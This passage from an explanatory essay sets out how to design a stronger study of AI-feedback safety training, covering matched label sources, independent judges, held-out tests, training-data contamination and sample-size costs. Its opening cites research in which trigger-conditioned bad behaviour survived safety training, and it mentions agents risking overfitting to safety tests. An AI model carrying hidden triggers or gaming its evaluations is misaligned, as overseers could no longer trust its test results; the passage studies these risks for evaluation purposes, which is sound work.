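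Some behaviour may also appear only in response to particular prompts. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training, including RLHF, failed to remove bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Tests without that trigger would not have revealed the behaviour.

### What a stronger study would look like

The main comparison is the matched one described at the start, between policies that differ only in the source of their labels. Both labellers should also work from the same written instructions and record uncertainty in the same way. Each policy would need several training runs, because many of the published differences are small enough to be due to chance in a single run.

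The judge that scores the results should come from a different model family than the labeller. People who don't know which policy wrote which answer should check a random sample from every policy, including answers that the judge passed. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with ranges, and making a weaker claim when they differ between models.

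Researchers should use tests that are unlike the training data, and should not use them to choose which version of a policy to report. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how to do part of this. AI agents spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that raised safety scores. This risked overfitting to the test, so a separate evaluator withheld some of the test data from them. Anthropic then tried the best method in multi-turn audits and on a model 4.5 times as large, and compared it with ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that such audits are only a proxy for real behaviour, and that it didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

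A model's training data may also include descriptions of a published test. In research from May 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by using models whose pretraining ended before the company published the test scenario.

A fuller study of AI feedback would add people who try to provoke harm and spend the same amount of time on each policy. It would also add agent tasks and harmless requests that only look dangerous. The human labels needn't be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 6% to 3%, people would have to read about 750 answers from each policy. With two policies and three readers per answer, that makes 4,500 judgments, which would cost perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 at a few dollars each.
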